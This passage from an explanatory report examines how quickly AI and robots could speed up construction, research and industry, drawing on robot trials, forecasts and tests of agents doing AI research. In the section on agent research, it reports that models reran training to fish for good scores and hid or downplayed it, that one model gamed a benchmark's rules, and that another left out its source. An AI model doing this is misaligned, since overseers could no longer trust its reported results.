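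Faster installation would have helped more. TSMC plans to take seven to 14 months, depending on the exact dates, to go from the second factory's first machines to volume production. At that pace, the first factory would have opened nine to 16 months sooner. The gain could be smaller, because the second factory's dates are still targets and the ceremony at the first may have come well before most of its machines. But workers who have already equipped one factory on the same site should need less time for the next.

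Paperwork takes up a larger share of a project's schedule when construction is fast. If Abilene's first buildings had also needed 11 months of design and permits before their 12 months of construction, halving the time spent on paperwork would have shortened the project by almost a quarter. The benefit of language models will therefore vary a lot between plants, and should be greatest for simple buildings on sites that already have power.

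### Excavators with empty cabs

Delays in earthworks usually delay the whole project, since contractors can't pour foundations until the ground is ready. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company founded by former engineers from the driverless-car company Waymo, adds sensors and a computer to ordinary excavators. *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's machines began paid work with nobody at the controls in mid-August 2026, after a year of supervised testing.

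Bedrock Robotics' first sites for operator-free excavators are in Texas and Nevada. In *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026), the company's technology chief, Kevin Peterson, explains that the machines clear earth, level the ground by cutting and filling, and make rough cuts before more detailed digging. A site manager sets the plan. The software, a machine-learning model trained on tens of thousands of hours of field data, then controls the digging and checks whether the machine is making progress. If the excavator gets stuck, the software contacts a person at the company.

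The most detailed figures come from a 130-acre site where the contractor Sundt was preparing the ground for a factory. Bedrock's excavators had moved more than 65,000 of a planned 700,000 cubic yards of earth and rock, and accounted for about 10% of excavator use on the site, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*. This work probably came before the switch to empty cabs, so someone was likely still sitting in each machine.

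Sundt chose a task that suited driverless excavators. Each one scooped from a prepared pile into trucks that stopped beside it, for up to 12 hours a day, seven days a week. People drove the trucks, so although an excavator could in principle dig through the night, the contractor would also need a night shift of truck drivers. Bedrock plans to link excavators, bulldozers and trucks so that they work together, which would remove this limit.

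Digging is hard even in these conditions. Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) points out that every scoop changes the ground the software has to interpret next. Water trucks and other vehicles also drive up unexpectedly. The paid deployments are good evidence that the machines can do useful work, but they would be better evidence of productivity if Bedrock published how much earth each machine moves per hour, how that compares with a skilled operator, and how often the software needs human help.

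### Solar panels, floor markings and drill holes

Solar farm construction has produced better measurements because installed panels are easy to count. Luminous Robotics tested its LUMI robot on 5,000 panels at a solar farm in Goorambat, Australia. The robot finds a panel with its cameras, lifts it and places it on a rail. One worker fastens the panel and another tightens the bolts.

Tenzin Crouch, who runs the company's Australian business, said the robot installed 75 panels an hour with this crew of two, about 3.3 times the manual output per person (Hava, 2026, *Rise of the robots*). That is close to the target of 3.5 times set by ARENA, the Australian government agency funding the trial.

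The gain over a whole shift was smaller. Crouch says a manual crew of six installs 600 to 700 panels per shift, while the robot might install 450. That is 100 to 117 panels per person by hand and 225 with the robot, about twice as many. At 75 an hour, 450 panels would take only six hours, so the 3.3 figure presumably compares the robot's uninterrupted pace with a manual crew's average over the day. Luminous also supplies a technician with each robot, and counting that person in the crew lowers the gain to between 1.3 and 1.5 times.

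A crew with one robot is therefore slower than a full manual crew, and a builder who wants to finish sooner needs more than one robot. The cost per watt was about the same as for manual installation. The robot's main advantages at this stage are that it does the heavy lifting and that the crew can be smaller, which helps because workers are hard to find for remote sites.

In California, four robots from the company Maximo helped install 100 megawatts of solar panels. Crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region, and the company expects 400 to 500 panels per shift, according to PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026). Both companies supplied their own figures, but they agree on roughly a doubling.

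Robots can also mark a building's plan on its floor so that workers know where the walls go. BuildOps, which sells software to contractors, describes a drywall job that would have taken a crew of two 348 hours by hand. One worker with a printing robot did it in 44 hours. The robot reduced labour by about 94%, but its rental and usage fees came to $17,202, so the total cost fell by 61%. The manual time is an estimate. Faster marking would let the building open sooner only if other workers had been waiting for the markings.

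Drilling is at an earlier stage because the robot has to control force as well as position. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) splits the drilling of one hole into five steps, from choosing the spot to withdrawing the drill, and compares ways of dividing them between a robot and a person wearing a virtual-reality headset. A person adjusts the drill's force continuously, but the robot follows fixed settings, which could cause trouble when the drill hits something unexpected, such as a steel bar in the concrete.

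### Why building sites are harder than production lines

On a production line, the work comes to the robot, and engineers can control the lighting, the floor and the position of each part. A construction robot has to move around a site that changes every day, where new scaffolding may block a corridor that was clear the day before. *Holistic Construction Automation with Modular Robots* (2024) gives this change as one reason robots have not raised productivity in construction as they have in manufacturing.

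In the Australian trial, the robot's cameras sometimes misjudged the position of panels and rails. Dust and changing light can also interfere with its sensors. Crouch says software that had worked in the company's indoor tests failed on a slope. Engineers issued 27 software updates in a month. A bad plan for where to leave the pallets of panels wasted another two days of a project that lasted only about a month.

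Setting up a robot is also less worthwhile on a building site. A factory can spend months on one workstation, as Agibot did, because it can then use the robot there for years and copy the set-up elsewhere. An electrician may finish a room in two days and never do the same job again. Robots have done best on sites that most resemble a production line, with thousands of nearly identical panels or truckloads. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) similarly finds that small, adaptable machines doing repetitive tasks have had the most success, although larger machines are starting to catch up.

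One way around the problem is a robot that workers can quickly change. The modular arm in *Holistic Construction Automation with Modular Robots* can be ready for a new task in minutes. Software works out the best combination of parts, a worker puts them together, and the arm drills by itself. Humanoid robots are another possibility, since stairs, ladders and tools suit the human body. But no humanoid was in regular use on a building site in August 2026, according to *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026). The robots it lists as in use lay bricks beside a mason, help workers lift heavy materials, or walk around taking pictures for inspections.

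### Could models direct human crews instead?

Even if robots are so far behind, a model might be able to guide human workers instead. It could watch through a worker's phone or headset camera, explain each step and check the result. Anyone with steady hands could then do skilled work, and construction could speed up without better robots.

TSMC's experience partly supports this idea. The company sent technicians from Taiwan to train local workers for a short time, which suggests that Arizona had capable people who lacked specific knowledge. A model with that knowledge could have coached thousands of workers at once, without flights or visas. But someone would first have had to record what the Taiwanese technicians knew. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, said that people in only a few places, mainly Taiwan and South Korea, had refined the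 skill of building these factories over decades, according to EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*. Much of that skill is probably not in any text that a model could learn from.

Nobody seems to have published a measured test of whether language models can coach people through work on a building site. The closest experiment is the laboratory trial in which novices gained little from chatbots, partly because they often could not tell when a model was wrong. A mistake with high-voltage cable or a toxic gas line can kill someone, whereas a pipetting mistake only ruins a sample. Many US states therefore require a licensed electrician to do or supervise electrical work, and a model cannot hold the licence. Coaching by newer models could work better, especially for people who already know a trade and need to learn an unfamiliar machine.

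Coaching also helps less when a project is short of people rather than expertise. Backpackers do much of the panel installation on Australian solar farms, so the job doesn't take years of training, yet builders struggle to find enough people who will stay at a remote site for six months. Abilene needed 7,000 people a day, and if better instructions had made each of them 20% more productive, it would still have needed more than 5,800. A model could help more people do skilled jobs, but contractors would still have to recruit, house and pay them, often in competition with other large projects nearby.

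Even a perfectly directed crew can install only the equipment that has arrived. A chip plant needs machines that few companies make, and a data centre needs transformers, turbines and chips. To supply more of these, manufacturers would have to expand their own factories, which also takes time, workers and equipment.

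## Forecasts of automated research and industry

Some forecasters expect AI to remove most of these limits, possibly within a few years. In their scenario, AI automates its own research first, because that work happens almost entirely on computers. The improved AI then speeds up other sciences and controls robots that build factories and more robots. So far, agents can do much of the engineering in AI research but struggle to invent useful methods. Automating AI research would help with the later steps, but experiments, robots and factories might still not advance as quickly.

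### The scenario in three steps

| Step | What AI would do | Physical work it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Invent, test and build better AI | Enough chips and electricity to run the experiments |
| Other research | Choose experiments, interpret results, develop medicines and machines | Laboratories that can keep up, or simulations that can replace some experiments |
| Industry | Direct human workers, then robots that build factories and more robots | Robots that can mine, build, assemble and repair with little help |

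The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote it with others. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and then improves itself until it far exceeds people at every mental task by the end of that year. It then directs people to convert car factories to make robots, and production reaches about a million robots a month roughly a year later.

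In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that its quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to 75% in July. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to take longer still, because growth in computing power and research staff would slow. The grades cover only the early part of the scenario, before any robots appear.

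In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner. He expects them to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. But he warns that cells and animals take time to grow, data may be missing, and laws and habits slow progress. He thinks the AI would gradually find ways around many of these obstacles, for example by designing drugs so effective that small trials could show that they work.

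Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up. To develop a single drug ten times faster, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the time it takes. The treatment periods in Insilico's trials of rentosertib account for about 11% of that drug's 11-year schedule, so even if everything else were instant, the speed-up would fall slightly short of tenfold. However, Amodei is forecasting the progress of a whole field, and companies could develop ten times as many drugs in parallel. They would need far more laboratories and trial patients, and the extra projects would not help much where each discovery depends on the one before it.

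In *The industrial explosion*, Hadshar and Davidson (2025), then at the research group Forethought, describe three stages of industrial automation. In the first, AI directs human workers, which the authors think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace those workers, and the robots and factories together can build a copy of themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. In the third, tiny machines assemble products from molecules and copy themselves in days or weeks.

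The first estimate depends partly on how much more productive the best workers are than average ones. A reader, David Manheim, objected that it assumes too little variation, so the gain could be larger. But novices in a real laboratory have gained little from chatbots in experiments so far, which suggests the gain may be smaller. The third estimate relies on comparisons with living things. Another reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate of copying. But bacteria multiply quickly in warm broth that already contains everything they need, while a factory has to mine, refine and transport its materials. Nobody has built a machine of this kind, so the estimate of days or weeks is much more speculative than the estimate of a year.

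### Can agents do AI research?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could match a recent human invention. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned from a large body of data. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

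On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO gives. But it made training much slower, and when scores are compared after similar training times, the figure falls to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. A laboratory using such agents would have to check every result, much as crystallographers had to check A-Lab's.

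Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

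Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on less clearly defined work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Those authors may have favoured their own approaches, and two papers are a small sample. But in a repeat with a different model and different software, the agents failed in the same ways.

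The agents' main weakness was judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by the team, reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They responded to negative reviews by adding caveats to their existing findings. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be.

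Models do better when the goal is a single number. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the record for quickly training a small image classifier on one chip, a task people had already put some effort into. The model also exploited gaps in the rules. Agents had more freedom in Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a November benchmark that gave five models 12 hours for each of 25 machine-learning problems and required them to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell below the target.

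AI companies report more progress on their own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* says Sol did this from a fairly vague prompt. The same article reports Anthropic's estimate that people make less than 10% of the decisions about research direction, while Claude handles the incremental work between major advances. These claims are compatible with the test results, because a company can automate much routine improvement before its models can invent something like SDPO. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no GPT-5.6 model reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

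The gap may close quickly. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the best models scored an average of 65% on tasks from the group's own work, such as planning research projects. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt. No published results appear to exist yet for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra on the SDPO test or the two unpublished papers.

AI has done much better in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof exactly, than in AI research, where experiments use expensive chip time and their results vary by chance. AI research is still much easier to automate than most laboratory work, because a program can start an experiment, read the score and try again without anyone touching a machine.

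### How better AI could help with physical work

An agent that could invent SDPO would be skilled at finding changes that raise a score, often within hours. That skill would not enable it to grip a wet bottle or shorten a 12-month trial. A drug developer may wait years for a score, and in some factories it would be unclear what to measure. Zhu and Cai point out that the 50% success rate behind METR's "time horizon" is far below the reliability many jobs require. They conclude that robots and self-driving laboratories have shown that machines can do certain tasks, but not that they can work unattended in unfamiliar conditions.

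Automated AI research could still improve these robots, most directly by producing models that learn from less data. A method that needed a tenth as much data would help as much as adding 360 robots to the 40 at the training centre in Cixi, and every robot maker could use it at once. Engineers would still need to run trials on each production line, but they could start sooner and with better robots.

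Better simulation could also help, more in some fields than others. Figure trained its balance controller entirely in simulation because the physics of a moving body is well understood. Cloth, glue and worn screws are harder to simulate, and human cells are harder still. An AI could write a faster simulator overnight, but it would need new measurements to discover what the simulator leaves out.

AI could also give people better instructions, as in Hadshar and Davidson's first stage, without any progress in robotics. But better instructions raise output less where workers or equipment are scarce, as they are on many building sites.

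King thinks machines can already do each part of science and that the remaining problem is combining them. He describes the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and considers progress ahead of schedule. The 2050 target is much later than the dates in *AI 2027*, although both forecasts assume that AI will do most scientific thinking.

### How fast robots could multiply

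The case for an industrial explosion depends only partly on how clever AI becomes. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues that the feedback loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. Doubling the number of robots and factories can roughly double the output of products, including more robots, while twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as many discoveries because the easier ones are made first.

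Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the speed of this loop from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. Together they show how much steel, electricity and equipment it takes to expand every industry at once. Binder then assumes that robots do all the work and that all output goes into expansion.

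On those assumptions, physical output doubles about once a year, which would increase it about a thousandfold in ten years. Including construction time makes the doubling time longer, but still well under two years. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Binder argues that growth is much slower today because a company that builds a second factory has to find people to work in it.

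The forecast depends far more on whether robots can do the work reliably than on their price. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work. This estimate is optimistic, since a humanoid robot at BMW works more slowly than a person and needs a second robot to take over while it charges. But even two robots that together did half a person's work would pay for themselves in under six months, not counting repairs and electricity.

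Binder largely assumes that large language models can automate laboratory and industrial work. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, so the machines are adequate. This is a good argument that robots are limited mainly by how well they are controlled, not by their hardware. It gives no date for when AI will overcome this limit, and Binder says current systems are not close to AGI.

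Long construction times may also matter more than the average suggests. Suppose output doubles every 18 months, but a chip plant takes 54 months to build, as TSMC's first Arizona factory did. Demand for chips would double three times before a new plant opened. To keep up, builders would need plants under construction with seven times the capacity of all existing plants. For buildings that take a year, the capacity under construction would need to be only about 60% of existing capacity. Robots might build chip plants faster, but they would first have to learn the specialised installation work that delayed TSMC.

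In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) measured how fast production is growing now. The following table compares their figures with the forecasts.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots made per year | 6 months | Trend, 2022–2025 |
| Four-legged robots made per year | 10 months | Trend, 2022–2025 |
| Robot arms made per year | About 8 years | Trend, 2022–2025 |
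| Output of a fully automated economy (Binder) | About 1 year | Calculation |
| Robots and their factories (Hadshar and Davidson) | About 1 year | Estimate |
| Molecular machines (Hadshar and Davidson) | Days or weeks | Speculation |

Humanoid production is growing faster than the industrial explosion would require, but from a base of only about 16,000 robots in 2025. Production of robot arms, which do much of the work in factories, is growing slowest. A company can sell many robots before any of them can build another, so the humanoid trend is weak evidence of when robots might start building more robots.

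Denain and Rivière also estimated what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, assuming that people would manage the expansion. Building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China at best and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can take six to ten months. The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world's entire current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

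They conclude that production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. *AI 2027* forecasts a million a month, or 12 million a year, about one year after superintelligence. Superintelligent managers would then have to achieve more in one year than people plausibly could in three. Industry can expand very quickly in an emergency. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. But synthetic rubber production, which started from almost nothing, took four years to scale up even with heavy government spending.

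Ten million robots would also be a small workforce compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If the robots worked around the clock at human speed, they would provide as many hours as about 42 million people working 40 hours a week. Output would need to double several more times before robots transformed the world economy.

### The slowest part of an economy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back a whole economy, which gives economists a general reason to doubt explosive growth. When machines make one product cheaply, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so overall growth depends more on the other products. For example, farming became vastly more productive in the twentieth century, but this did not speed up cutting hair or building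 houses.

Binder replies that people freed from automated jobs could move to the remaining ones. If machines did 19 tasks out of 20, everyone could work on the twentieth, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is Amdahl's law applied to labour, where the limit on growth is 1 divided by the share of work that machines cannot do. If people still had to do 30% of the work, the limit would be 3.3-fold.

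Workers also have to be able to do the remaining jobs. Office workers could learn to load pallets within days, but becoming an electrician or a surgeon takes years. Binder's strongest point is that an industrial sector doesn't need every human service, so factories can multiply even if haircuts and childcare stay expensive. The bottlenecks that matter are those inside industry, such as installing precision machines, repairing robots and getting permission to build.

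The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to take decades for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from the slower process of adopting them. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. In dangerous work, testing and regulation slow adoption further. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and explain why they find it hard to see a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

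Binder thinks adoption would delay the explosion by only a few years. He argues that an AI worker with general skills could fit into an existing company much as a new employee does, and that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. He expects regulation to fail in the long run, because any country that allowed robots would become far richer than its neighbours.

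The argument about regulation is stronger for some industries than for others, so competition between countries may speed up mining and manufacturing much more than medicine or construction. A steelmaker can move to a country with looser rules and export the steel. A drug company can build its factory anywhere, but to sell the drug in Europe it must still follow European manufacturing rules and run trials that European regulators accept. Power stations, homes and roads have to be built where people need them.

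Economists should not treat today's AI as the best there will be. Daron Acemoglu's widely cited 2024 estimate is that AI will add about 1% to US output over ten years. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for the whole decade, which has already proved wrong. Neither side can calculate the limit on AI's contribution to output without knowing what share of physical work will remain hard to automate, and for how long.

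### Most forecasters expected too little

Recent forecasts of AI progress have underestimated it more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

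Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the typical AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054. The typical expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI announced such a solution in September 2026.

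Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on AI research engineering but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. People seem able to extend a trend for a year but underestimate how far it will go over several years.

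Todd scores forecasts of mathematics, programming, software tasks, company revenue and the use of AI at work, but none of these is a measure of physical work. The closest measures are total economic output and employment. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on either by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. At the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, a small share but more than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

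This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI research, which resembles the subjects where people underestimated progress. It is weaker evidence about factories and clinical trials, because feedback from work with robots and patients comes much more slowly than in mathematics, where a model can attempt thousands of problems in a day and have its answers checked immediately.

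The expert panel was asked about one physical job, driving. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, members had to predict what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. This measure is useful because it counts work that customers chose to pay for, and because driverless cars have a longer history than any other robot that works among the public.

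### Waymo's long road to paid service

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. By the end of 2010, its cars had driven ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, with a person ready to take over. In 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. Waymo started charging for rides in the Phoenix area in 2018, usually with an employee behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, more than 11 years after the first prototype.

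By May 2025, Waymo was operating in four metropolitan areas, according to Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025). Growth was much faster once the cars were reliable enough, with announced paid rides rising from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week less than a year later. If humanoid robots follow the same path, widespread use could come a decade after impressive demonstrations, and could then grow faster than people expect.

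Part of the delay came from the need to prove that self-driving cars were safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a short test without a death shows very little. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to drive that far.

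Factory robots can often avoid this problem. A manufacturer can put them behind a fence and stop them when something goes wrong, and most mistakes damage parts or cause short delays rather than kill people. Showing that a robot such as the G2 is reliable may take weeks instead of years. Today's robot makers also start with models that can recognise almost any object, which Google's engineers did not have in 2009.

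In other ways, driving is easier to automate than manual work. A car only has to steer, brake and accelerate without hitting anything, while a robot that sews or installs pipes has to touch things constantly, with the right force. Waymo could also spend 15 years improving one skill and use it in every city. A robot maker has to sell many different skills, often to customers who each need only a few robots.
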